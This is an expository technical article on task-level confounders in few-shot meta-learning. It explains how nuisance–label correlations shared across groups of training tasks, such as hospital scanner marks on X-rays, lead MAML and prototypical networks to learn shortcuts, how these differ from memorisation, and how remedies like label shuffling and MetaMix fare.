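# Task-level confounders in few-shot meta-learning: how groups of training tasks teach shortcuts, and how to detect and reduce them

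## What few-shot meta-learning is and what a task-level confounder is

Few-shot meta-learning trains a machine-learning model on many small, related problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of labelled examples. This is useful when a problem, such as identifying a rare disease or a rare bird call, lacks the large labelled collection that ordinary supervised training needs. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes meta-learning as an approach that "treats entire tasks as training examples". Recent papers apply it to medical images: *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) uses it to outline the wall of a heart chamber from 5, 10 or 20 labelled scans, and *ABO-Med* (2026) uses it for classification.

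Related problems can share coincidental patterns as well as useful structure. Suppose the training problems come from a few hospitals, and in most of them an irrelevant detail of the image is correlated with disease. A model trained on all of them can learn to diagnose from that detail, and then make errors at a hospital where the correlation is absent or reversed.

### Tasks and the two loops of meta-training

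A task, or episode, is one small learning problem. Its support set holds the few labelled examples to which the learner adapts, and its query set holds further examples that test the adapted learner. Adaptation means the change in the learner's predictions that the support set brings about. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled support examples of each, so a two-way five-shot diagnosis task offers ten labelled scans, five diseased and five healthy. In most benchmarks the test tasks use classes that never occur in training. (The letters are not standard: some papers write K for the number of classes.)

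Meta-training consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner adapts to one task's support set. In the outer loop, the training procedure measures the adapted learner's errors on that task's query set and adjusts the learner's starting point so that adaptation would have worked better. This repeats over thousands of tasks. Within a single task, the query error resembles a test score, but it is the training signal for the whole system, so the outer loop reinforces any strategy that reduces it, sound or not.

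Finn and colleagues' algorithm, MAML, is the best-known version. The learner starts every task from the same parameters θ. For task i, with support set Sᵢ and query set Qᵢ, it takes one or a few gradient steps on the support loss L:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

The outer loop then moves the starting point to reduce the query loss of the adapted parameters, summed over a batch of tasks:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Qᵢ)

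Here α and β are step sizes, and the outer gradient is with respect to θ. Since θᵢ′ depends on θ, that gradient passes through the inner step and involves second derivatives. Only θ carries over between tasks, because each set of adapted parameters is used for a single task. At test time, the learner takes the inner steps from θ on a new support set and then makes its predictions.

Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced the same month, adapt without any gradient step. A neural network f turns each example into a point in a space, called its embedding. The learner averages the embedded support examples of each class k to get a prototype cₖ, and gives a query x the class whose prototype is nearest. In training it uses a soft version of the rule, where d is a distance:

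p(y = k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

The outer loop adjusts the embedding f to make the correct class probable on the query examples. Snell and colleagues showed that, with squared Euclidean distance, the resulting classifier is linear in the embedding, with weights 2cₖ and offset −‖cₖ‖². The support set therefore determines only the class means cₖ. The embedding, which is fixed before the means are computed, determines which differences between images count as large.

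### A hospital example

Ten hospitals each supply many diagnosis tasks, such as detecting pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, or an enlarged heart. Every task is two-way, with images classified as diseased or healthy. Each hospital also has a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. In eight hospitals, staff use this scanner for the sickest patients, so the mark correlates with disease. In the other two, it is used in a screening van for people who are mostly well, so the mark correlates with health.

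Each hospital's tasks form a task group, a set of tasks with a common origin. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers usually build groups from whatever metadata a dataset has. A core feature, such as lung shadowing in the pneumonia tasks, is one whose relation to the label holds in every task group. The scanner mark is a nuisance feature because its relation to the label varies between groups. A shortcut, such as "marked scans are diseased", is a prediction rule that relies on a nuisance feature and fails when that feature's correlation with the label changes.

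A task-level confounder is a property of a task group that creates the same nuisance–label correlation in all the group's tasks. In the example, the confounder is the hospital's policy on who gets the portable scanner, not the mark itself. That policy makes the mark correlate with the label in the same direction in the pneumonia, fluid and heart tasks. A new task is matched if its correlation is the same as in the eight-hospital majority, neutral if the mark is unrelated to disease, and reversed if the mark correlates with health.

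Some invented numbers show why a learner might adopt a shortcut. Suppose the mark appears on 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones in the eight hospitals, and these figures are swapped in the other two. Every task has equal numbers of both classes. A learner that always follows the mark is right 90% of the time in eight hospitals and 10% in two, or 74% on average. A learner that reads only the lungs and is right 70% of the time everywhere has a lower average, though it is far more accurate at the two hospitals where the shortcut fails.

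A few-shot learner that uses the prototype rule could encode such a preference in its embedding. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates: the first is 1 if lung signs are present, the second is w if the mark is present, and each is 0 otherwise. In a five-shot support set, four of the diseased scans and one of the healthy scans carry the mark, so the prototypes are (1, 0.8w) for disease and (0, 0.2w) for health. A diseased patient scanned without the mark has the embedding (1, 0), which is a squared distance of 0.64w² from the disease prototype and 1 + 0.04w² from the healthy one. The learner classifies this patient correctly only if w is below about 1.3. Above that, it applies the prototype rule correctly but classifies the patient as healthy despite the lung signs.

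### How realistic the scanner mark is

Real chest X-rays show a confounder similar to the one in the invented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on about 158,000 radiographs from three US hospital systems. A network correctly identified the source system for 99.95% of test images from the National Institutes of Health and 99.98% from Mount Sinai, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. The marks a scanner left on its images were therefore linked to disease within one hospital, though much more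 weakly than in the invented example.

They also isolated the effect by assembling training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between two hospital systems. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. When both systems had a 5% pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on new scans from those systems and 0.732 on scans from a third. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the other system 0.1%, the score rose to 0.899 on new scans from those two systems and fell to 0.641 on scans from the third. The third system contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the direction of the change is hard to explain unless the networks were using hospital identity. The experiment shows that the marks exist and that networks use them. Because these were ordinary classifiers trained on thousands of images, it doesn't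 show what a few-shot learner carries from one task to the next.

Newer models still have this problem. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large pretrained models for tissue slides. For each image, they took the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one model had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. In the worst model, when a nearest-neighbour classifier made a mistake, the closest neighbours of the wrongly chosen class came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A prototype rule would use the same distances, so I would expect similar problems, particularly when the support set mixes centres unevenly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later analysis of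 20 models by Kömen and colleagues found none fully robust.

### The causal graph

The example fits a small causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

```
disease Y ──────────────────> lung signs C ────> image X
disease Y ──[task group G]──> scanner mark Z ──> image X
```

The group G sits on the lower arrow because it sets how strongly, and in which direction, the mark goes with disease. The upper arrow is the same everywhere. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the formal version. They consider a family of distributions of the form

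p_G(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_G(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

where only the middle factor, the relation of nuisance to label, differs between members. They prove that the best possible predictor for one member can do worse on another than a predictor that never looks at the image. More data from the first member would not help, since the predictor was already optimal there.

*Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) extends this graph to meta-learning. A task variable controls how common the disease is and how it appears in the image, while the environment (the hospital) controls the nuisance–label relation. The paper assumes that task and environment are independent, and that the nuisance depends on the task only through the label. These assumptions formalize the idea that one correlation runs through all of a hospital's tasks. Real hospitals will satisfy them only roughly, because a portable scanner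 is used on more patients with pneumonia than with a broken wrist.

"Confounder" usually means a common cause of two things. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, the hospital is a confounder in this sense because it influences both the token in the corner and the rate of disease. When each task comes from a single hospital, the hospital does not vary within a task, but it determines the correlation that appears in every one of those tasks.

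### What is not a task-level confounder

A misleading correlation may be confined to one support set. Suppose half of all scans, chosen at random, carry a mark. A two-way one-shot support set has one diseased and one healthy scan, and half the time exactly one of them carries the mark, which then separates the classes perfectly. Larger support sets make this rarer, and with five shots per class it happens in one task in 512. The mark is as likely to fall on the diseased scans as on the healthy ones, so over many training tasks the outer loop gets no consistent signal from it.

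Experimenters can also build such a correlation on purpose. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds, then changes the pairing between support and query sets. Many few-shot methods then lose much of their accuracy, including methods that score similarly on standard tests. This correlation is not entirely separate from one shared across tasks, because the support and query sets in the training tasks mostly keep the same pairings. A learner may therefore learn to use backgrounds in general, even though no single background means the same thing in every task.

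With a task-level confounder, the accidental correlation does not average out across tasks. It runs in the same direction in all the tasks from the eight hospitals, including their query sets, so the outer loop rewards the shortcut. Adding labelled scans from the same hospitals does not help, because they contain the same correlation.

A change of domain is different again. Suppose a new hospital's scanner makes every image darker, diseased and healthy alike. Accuracy may drop because the learner has never seen such images, but nothing in them points to the wrong label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this diversity shift, and call a changed link between familiar features and labels correlation shift. They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with p its distribution in training and q in testing:

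diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values that occur in both

For the scanner mark, moving from a matched hospital to a reversed one gives a correlation shift of 0.8, and moving to a neutral one gives 0.4. The diversity shift is 0 in both cases. For brightness, the correlation shift is 0 and the diversity shift is 1 if the new scanner's range does not overlap the old one's.

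The distinction matters because most of the training methods Ye and colleagues tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. They also found that Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals, mainly shows diversity shift, though a real hospital can bring both kinds at once. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence of a confounder, and one has to check whether the errors vary with the mark. The same caution applies to few-shot benchmarks. *MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard cross-domain ones train on some image collections, such as birds and aircraft, and test on another, such as flowers, which does not reproduce a broken correlation between context and label.

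Two related terms differ from "task-level confounder" as used here. Memorisation is solving the training tasks without using their support sets, which a learner can do without any nuisance feature. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) use "task confounder" more narrowly in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, for features that genuinely matter in one training task and that the learner then uses to predict another task's labels. For example, an enlarged heart outline is good evidence in the heart task, but it is a task confounder in their sense if the learner relies on it to diagnose pneumonia, even if no scanner ever printed a mark.

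## How a correlation shared by many tasks misleads adaptation

In a hospital where the correlation is reversed, most marked scans are healthy, so a support set from that hospital contains evidence against the shortcut. Whether a few-shot learner uses that evidence depends on what meta-training has already fixed, and that depends on how the training tasks assign labels.

In the hospital tasks, "diseased" means the same thing every time. Most image benchmarks shuffle the labels instead. Each task takes, say, five random classes and numbers them in random order, so class 3 in one task may be class 1 in the next. Yin, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) that shuffling stops any single fixed rule from solving all the tasks, so the learner has to use the support set. They also point out that some problems don't allow shuffling. In their example, a system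 suggests prescriptions and each patient is a task. Symptoms and prescriptions are too closely related to pair at random, and the same is true of scans and diagnoses.

With fixed labels, the learner can acquire a prior that links the nuisance feature to a particular class. Shuffling the labels rules out this prior, but the learner can still acquire a similarity measure that gives the nuisance feature too much weight.

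### Fixed labels: a prior about the nuisance

An ideal Bayesian learner is a useful reference point here. It knows the exact mix of training tasks, treats that mix as its prior for a new task, and updates on the support set S by Bayes' rule. For a query x and task groups g, it predicts

p(y | x, S) ∝ p(y) Σ_g p(g | S) p(x | y, g)

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes that this kind of prediction is the optimum of the meta-training objective, and small networks get close to it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14 simple prediction and decision tasks with known optimal solutions, and the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. An experiment in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) is closer to the hospital case, because the learner had to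 work out which of two families a task came from. A transformer trained on an even mix of linear and nonlinear regression tasks matched the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. After three or four examples, it did about as well as an ideal learner that knew the family in advance. In MAML, the starting parameters act as the prior, according to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020).

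Now suppose there are two task groups, A and B. The core feature points to the correct class 80% of the time in both. The nuisance points to the correct class 90% of the time in A and 10% in B. The two classes are equally common, the features err independently, and 95% of training tasks come from A. Let m be the probability that the nuisance points to the correct class on the next example. With no support examples,

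m = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The choice of feature matters only when the two disagree. The learner then compares two possibilities:

nuisance right, core wrong: 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.172

core right, nuisance wrong: 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.112

It follows the nuisance, as it would for any m above 0.8. Its accuracy is 90% on tasks from A and 10% on tasks from B.

Next, give the learner one support example in which the nuisance points to the wrong class. Such an example has probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, so

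p(A | S) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.140 = 0.68

m = 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.64

This is below 0.8, so the learner switches to the core feature. The core feature's value in that support example makes no difference, because the feature is equally reliable in both groups and so gives no information about which group the task came from.

If 99.5% of training tasks come from A, the same contrary example is not enough:

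p(A | S) = 0.0995 / (0.0995 + 0.0045) = 0.957, so m = 0.87

A second contrary example lowers p(A | S) to 0.71 and m to 0.67, so the core feature becomes the better predictor. If all the training tasks come from A, the prior probability of B is zero. Bayes' rule then keeps its posterior probability at zero, so m stays at 0.9 however many contrary examples the support set contains.

### What it takes to overturn the prior

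The learner starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of A when A supplies 95% of tasks, and 199 to 1 when it supplies 99.5%. Each example that contradicts the shortcut divides the odds by 9, and each example that fits it multiplies them by 9. The learner follows the nuisance as long as the odds exceed 7 to 1, where m is 0.8. Contrary examples must therefore outnumber fitting ones by some margin before the learner stops following it. Making tasks from outside A ten times rarer raises that margin by only about one example.

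Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general version. They measure how far the tasks that an ideal learner still considers plausible are from the true task θ*, on average. After T examples, this error is at most

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · log(1/π(θ*)) / T, plus terms of order (log T)/T

where π(θ*) is the prior weight of the true task and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the measure of distance. Rarity enters only through a logarithm, so rare exceptions are costly but recoverable. A task with zero prior weight is different, and there the error no longer vanishes as examples accumulate.

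In a real B task, some support examples fit the shortcut by chance. Averaging over these possibilities gives the ideal learner's accuracy on B:

| Training tasks from A | No support examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 73% | 67% | 89% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 10% | 10% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The dip from 73% to 67% in the top row is a real effect. When the two examples are of different kinds, they cancel each other out and leave the shortcut in place. The learner minimises its average error over all training tasks, and that average improves, but nothing in the objective specifically protects B.

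The 90% figures also need careful interpretation, since the core feature alone would give 80%. Once the odds fall below 1 to 7, the learner reverses how it uses the nuisance. It has inferred which way the mark points at this hospital, but it still relies on the mark. This fails in a neutral task, where the nuisance matches the label half the time, because a learner whose prior contains only A and B treats chance runs as evidence for one or the other. With the 95% prior, its accuracy on neutral tasks falls from 65% with one support example to 56% with ten and 52% with a hundred, because the true task is not in its prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general weakness of such a learner, which "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture".

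When the nuisance is more reliable, the learner is more likely to start with it but needs fewer contrary examples to switch to the core feature. If the nuisance were right 82% of the time in A and 18% in B, with 95% of tasks from A, m would start at 0.79 and the learner would begin with the core feature. When 99.5% of tasks come from A, the learner switches after two contrary examples if the rates are 90% and 10%, and after one if they are 99% and 1%. These counts assume that the exceptional tasks reverse the correlation just as reliably. If the exceptional tasks are neutral instead, and the nuisance is right 90% of the time in A, contrary examples are less common in the exceptional tasks and each one divides the odds by only 5. A neutral task then needs about 3.4 times as many support examples as a reversed one, based on the average change in log odds.

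The case in the bottom row of the table is more common in practice than it may look, because its likelihood depends on the number of groups, not the number of tasks. Suppose 5% of all hospitals are reversed and a training set draws on ten hospitals at random. The chance that it includes no reversed hospital is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Adding thousands of tasks from the same ten hospitals doesn't change that chance, and worst-group training can't give extra weight to a group that is absent.

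Two experiments resemble this bottom row. McConnell trained a neural process, a network that condenses the support set into a summary and predicts from it, on synthetic data with one nuisance–label relation, then reversed that relation for testing. When the tasks were otherwise identical, the test loss was 126 with either 3 or 100 support examples. When each task also had its own offset in the inputs, the loss fell from 205 with 3 examples to 143 with 100. Better estimates of the offset may explain some of that fall, and 143 is still more than three times the loss of about 44 for a version trained to remove the nuisance.

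Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained an 80-million-parameter transformer to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background usually matches the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 support examples as with 2. Every training sequence used the same task, so the model could ignore the support set without performing worse in training, and an ideal learner would also have ignored it.

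### Shuffled labels: a similarity measure

When labels are shuffled for each task, the scanner mark cannot predict whether an example is in class 1 or class 2 until the model has seen the support set. But the embedding carries over from task to task, including whatever weight it gives the mark.

Take two features with values of 1 or −1, and let the learner measure distance as

d(x, c) = w_core (x_core − c_core)² + w_nuisance (x_nuisance − c_nuisance)²

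In a one-shot task, as Snell and colleagues note, each prototype is simply the single support example. Let the prototypes be (1, 1) for the first class and (−1, −1) for the second, with the core feature written first. A query from the first class has the usual core feature but the other class's nuisance, (1, −1). Its distances are

to the first prototype: w_core × 0 + w_nuisance × 4 = 4 w_nuisance

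to the second prototype: w_core × 4 + w_nuisance × 0 = 4 w_core

The learner misclassifies the query exactly when w_nuisance exceeds w_core. Swapping the class names doesn't change this, because the query stays nearest to the same support image.

To see why meta-training would produce such weights, apply the reliabilities from the Bayesian example to two-way one-shot tasks. The support examples can now be atypical too, and the learner guesses if the distances tie. These are the resulting accuracies:

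| Task | Nuisance has the larger weight | Core has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 85% | 78% |
| Reversed | 85% | 78% |
| Neutral | 59% | 68% |
| Matched support set, reversed query set | 21% | 58% |

The reversed row shows the main difference from the case of fixed labels. A nuisance that matches the label 10% of the time separates two classes as well as one that matches it 90% of the time, because the support set shows the direction of the correlation. Adding reversed hospitals to the training set therefore does not discourage the shortcut. Neutral tasks do, but in this example they would have to make up about 44% of training before the larger core weight had the better average. The *SpurAudio* benchmark deliberately creates the situation in the bottom row.

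Natural images show a similar effect. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) cropped images from part of a standard benchmark by hand, leaving only the main object. They trained prototypical networks and a second type of classifier on either the full or the cropped images, then tested them on new classes. When the test images showed only the object, the models trained on crops did much better. A rule linking a particular background to a particular class could not have transferred to new classes, so training on full images had probably taught the models to use background when comparing images. On full test images, however, the models trained on full images did slightly better, which Luo and colleagues attributed to the crop-trained models never having seen a cluttered scene.

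Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, studied the weights directly. For a two-class task, they derived the best weight for each feature, on the assumption that features are uncorrelated within a class:

weight ∝ |difference between the class means| / (sum of the spreads within the two classes)

In the example above, this gives the core feature a weight of 0.75 in every task. The nuisance gets 1.33 in matched and reversed tasks and 0 in neutral ones, so a weight that suits the training tasks can be badly wrong for a new one. Luo, Xu and Xu took a prototypical network trained on everyday objects and replaced its implicit weights with these ideal ones. Average accuracy on five-shot, two-class tasks from ten datasets rose from 80.7% to 87.7%. The gain was only 2.6 points on new classes from the training benchmark, but 13.8 points on fungi. A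 few-shot learner could not compute these weights, since they require statistics from the whole target dataset. The experiment didn't isolate a nuisance correlation, but it does show that networks carry their old feature weights into tasks that need different ones.

In a neutral task, more support examples reduce the nuisance's effect on a prototype rule because each class's average nuisance value approaches zero. Chance differences between the class averages shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting three times the nuisance weight takes roughly nine times as many examples. In a matched task, the classes differ on the nuisance by more than chance, so the patient with the unusual mark is still misclassified however large the support set is.

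Luo, Xu and Xu tested support sets of up to 400 images per class. They applied a simple correction that evens out the feature weights, and took its benefit as a sign of how much bias remained. For the nearest-prototype rule, the benefit stayed about the same at every support set size. For a linear classifier trained on the support set, the benefit declined as examples were added, because the classifier can learn its own weights. The benefit disappeared when they retrained the whole network on the support set, but retraining did worse than the other methods when there were few examples.

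*From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which extends this work, suggests why small support sets are so vulnerable. Keeping only the most useful 1–5% of features often improved accuracy in few-shot tasks. Most of the other features varied a lot within each class but little between classes, so with few examples they mainly added noise to the comparison.

### Where real networks depart from the ideal learner

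*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* notes that a network must be flexible enough to represent the Bayesian prediction, and that no known theorem guarantees training will find it. Mikulik and colleagues tested networks with enough memory for tasks that have short, simple solutions; versions with too little memory could not perform optimally. Diagnosis from images is much harder, so the exact thresholds in the worked examples should not carry over, though the direction of each effect probably does.

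Having few training tasks is another source of error. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks whose parameters came from distributions with more or fewer extreme values. More extreme values improved performance on test tasks far from the average when training tasks were unlimited, but not when they were few. By analogy, a few exceptional hospitals may protect a network less than the Bayesian calculation implies.

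Gradient steps are also a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose a MAML-style learner takes a weighted sum of two features, each 1 or −1, with weight a for the core feature and b for the nuisance, and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. It starts from the ideal weights for the 95% case with no support examples, a = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and b = ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. On an example where the core feature is right and the nuisance is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of 39%. One gradient step of size α then raises a and lowers b by 0.61α each, so the core feature overtakes the nuisance only if α is above about 0.35. If both features are wrong, both weights fall by the same amount and the nuisance stays ahead. An ideal learner would draw the same conclusion about the nuisance from either example. The outer loop can choose a starting point that adapts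 better than this one, but training doesn't favor such a starting point if it contains no exceptions.

Gradient-based learners have one advantage over the ideal learner. They can still reduce a weight that every training task supported, whereas the ideal learner can never raise a prior of zero. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that MAML can in principle still learn from a new task's support set, but that a poor starting point makes this difficult with little data.

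Finally, the ideal learner ranks features by reliability, but a network can use only the features it can extract from the image. In the bird experiment, a simple classifier could read the bird type from the image embeddings with about 95% accuracy, but the background with only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the embedding's dimensions in each training sequence, which forced the transformer to use its support set, and the gap between the usual and the worst bird–background combinations narrowed to about 5 points. They then added a strong background signal to the embeddings without changing the background's correlation with the label. Ordinary training now did far worse on the unusual combinations than training with balanced backgrounds in the queries, whereas the difference had been small with the original embeddings.

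## Telling a shared shortcut from memorised tasks

The transformer in the bird experiment did not use its support set, which is memorisation, and relied on the background, which is a shortcut. Papers often mention the two problems together. For example, *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), which treats each user of a language model as a task, attributes its negative result to memorisation or shortcuts without separating them. The difference matters because several well-known remedies target memorisation, and a learner can stop memorising but still use the shortcut.

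### What memorisation is

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with predicting an object's orientation. Each task is one object with its own reference pose, and the network must predict the object's angle from that pose, given an image of it rotated on a table. For an unfamiliar object, the network can learn the reference pose only from the support set. But with just 50 training objects, it can identify the object in the query image and store all 50 reference poses in its weights. It then predicts well on new images of those objects without using the support set, whereas an ordinarily overfitted model fails on new examples of the same problem. The memorising network fails on the 15 test objects because it has no stored pose for them and never learned to infer one.

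Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation by the condition

I(ŷ; S | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the prediction for query x, S is the support set and θ is the trained starting point. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much S reveals about ŷ once x and θ are given. A value of zero means that the prediction does not depend on the support set. This does harm only if the support set contains information that the query lacks, so that I(y; S | x) is much larger for the true label y. A model that reads lung signs the same way in every hospital would meet the definition of memorisation, and it would work perfectly well if those signs mean the same thing everywhere.

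In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, the tasks were sine waves of different amplitudes. MAML and a neural process learned these easily, but both memorised the training tasks once the researchers added the amplitude to the input as a code that identified the task. Hospital images carry a similar code if a network can identify the hospital from them.

Network size also matters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Deconfounding in Meta-learning*, used MAML to train a shallow and a deeper network on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training character had a fixed class number, and tasks had 20 classes, so chance was 5%. Before any adaptation, the deeper network classified 98.6% of training queries correctly and the shallow one 14.4%. After adaptation on new characters, the deeper network scored 8.8% and the shallow one 87.4%.

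High accuracy before adaptation is the usual sign of memorisation, and Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) also check for it in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*. But it is a poor test for shortcuts. When labels are fixed, the model could reach high accuracy by using lung signs, scanner marks or stored details of the training tasks. Shuffling the labels keeps accuracy before adaptation near chance, whether or not the embedding gives scanner marks too much weight.

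### Mutually exclusive tasks

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single fixed function can solve all of them. In an example from Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another does the reverse. Shuffling class labels creates such conflicts on purpose. Rajendran and colleagues treat the shuffle as a random key ε, which changes the original label Y to Y′ in both the support and query sets. They prove that

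H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

if the input, the original label and the key correspond one-to-one with the input and the new label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Swapping two class names at random adds one bit, which the query image can't supply. The learner has to get it from the support set, so memorisation no longer works.

However, the learner can get that bit from the scanner mark, because the support set shows which class most marked scans belong to. Given that direction and the reliabilities used earlier, the mark supplies 0.53 bits about a query's label and the core feature supplies 0.28. These are the same amounts as before the shuffle, so training still rewards using the mark.

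Rajendran and colleagues found that shuffling labels can leave a learner's accuracy unchanged. They trained several learners on Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday objects, under three conditions: fixed groups of five classes with fixed labels, the same groups with shuffled labels, and new random groups each time. MAML's accuracy rose from 30.2% with fixed labels to 42.7% with shuffled labels and 46.0% with new groups. Prototypical networks scored 32.5% on the fixed groups with or without shuffling, and 37.2% with new groups. A prototype rule works the same way whichever label each class gets, so shuffling labels within a group can't change the weight that its embedding gives to a nuisance.

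The bird experiment is a more direct example. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained one version with shuffled embedding dimensions and balanced backgrounds in the queries. It clearly used its support set, since swapping the two class labels at test time lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. On test images with a much stronger background signal, it correctly classified 100% of birds with the usual background and 0% of the others.

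What if a fixed rule works for most tasks but not all? Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, studied this case in state-space models, which read a sequence using a fixed amount of memory. Each of P inputs had a permanent label, but every training sequence flipped each label with probability ε, and the model had to report the label shown in that sequence. A memorised rule is right with probability 1 − ε, and only a model that reads the sequence can do better. At the start of training in a simplified model, the ratio of growth in reading to growth in memorisation is

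Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

where α is the fraction of the relevant example's signal that remains when the query arrives. With 20 inputs and 5% of labels flipped, this is 2.5 if half the signal remains and 0.18 if a tenth does. In the second case, the model memorises first and may take a very long time to learn the better solution. By analogy, a few reversed hospitals may give a real network a reason to use its support set long before it actually does so.

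### Three remedies for memorisation

MR-MAML, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, limits how much the starting point can store. The network draws each weight that it does not adapt from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread, and training minimises

query loss + β · KL(N(θ_μ, θ_σ) ‖ N(0, I))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution is from a standard normal one. This penalty grows as the weights become more precise, and β sets its strength. Storing 50 reference poses takes many precise weights, more than inferring a pose from the support set does. The penalty doesn't apply to the adapted weights, so the learner can still make full use of the support set.

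Mean squared error on the pose problem fell from 5.39 with MAML to 2.26. On Omniglot with fixed labels, accuracy in 20-way one-shot tasks rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The pose comparison was partly unfair, though. Rajendran and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had worsened the MAML baseline, and that removing it alone cut the baseline's error to 3.74.

A penalty on stored information is poorly suited to removing a shortcut. The rule "marked scans are diseased" is probably simpler to compute than a reading of the lungs, so a strong penalty could even favour it. Yin and colleagues saw a related failure when they limited the information in the network's activations instead of its weights. Some networks still memorised the training tasks, which they explain by the prediction containing so few bits that it fits within the limit.

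Rajendran and colleagues change the labels instead. Where shuffling is impossible, as with angles, they add the same random amount to every label in a task's support and query sets, so the learner must work out the offset from the support set. On pose prediction without weight decay, this reduced MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34, about the same as MR-MAML's. The offset doesn't change the differences between a task's labels, so a nuisance feature that predicts those differences in all the training tasks still predicts them afterwards.

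Their paper also describes learner overfitting, in which the learner uses support sets on its training tasks but can't use them on new tasks. On Mini-ImageNet with fixed labels, the random seed alone determined whether MAML showed learner overfitting or memorisation. If a learner adapts but relies on a shared shortcut, the result looks much like learner overfitting. Training on more tasks from the same hospitals might fix overfitting, but it would not remove the shortcut.

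Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that a constant offset is too easy to learn, because the network only has to adjust one bias term. Their method, MetaMix, blends support and query examples in the outer loop:

x_mix = λx_s + (1 − λ)x_q, y_mix = λy_s + (1 − λ)y_q

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the blending can happen in the input or in a hidden layer. The tests covered 4,276 drug assays, and the task for each assay was to predict how strongly compounds act on a protein. In one group of 100 test assays, the mean squared correlation between prediction and measurement rose from 0.367 to 0.413 with the strongest base learner. Blending query examples only with each other reached 0.388, so nearly half of the gain came from ordinary data augmentation.

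Blending preserves a shared correlation. If the mark appears on 10% of healthy scans (y = 0) and 90% of diseased ones (y = 1), its average intensity is 0.1 + 0.8y, and blended scans fall on the same line. For classification, Yao and colleagues add Channel Shuffle, which replaces some of one class's features with another's but keeps the label. This could break the link between mark and disease in some training tasks, but because it replaces features at random, it breaks the link between lung signs and disease just as often and so doesn't favour lung signs over the mark.

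### The shared label space as a confounder

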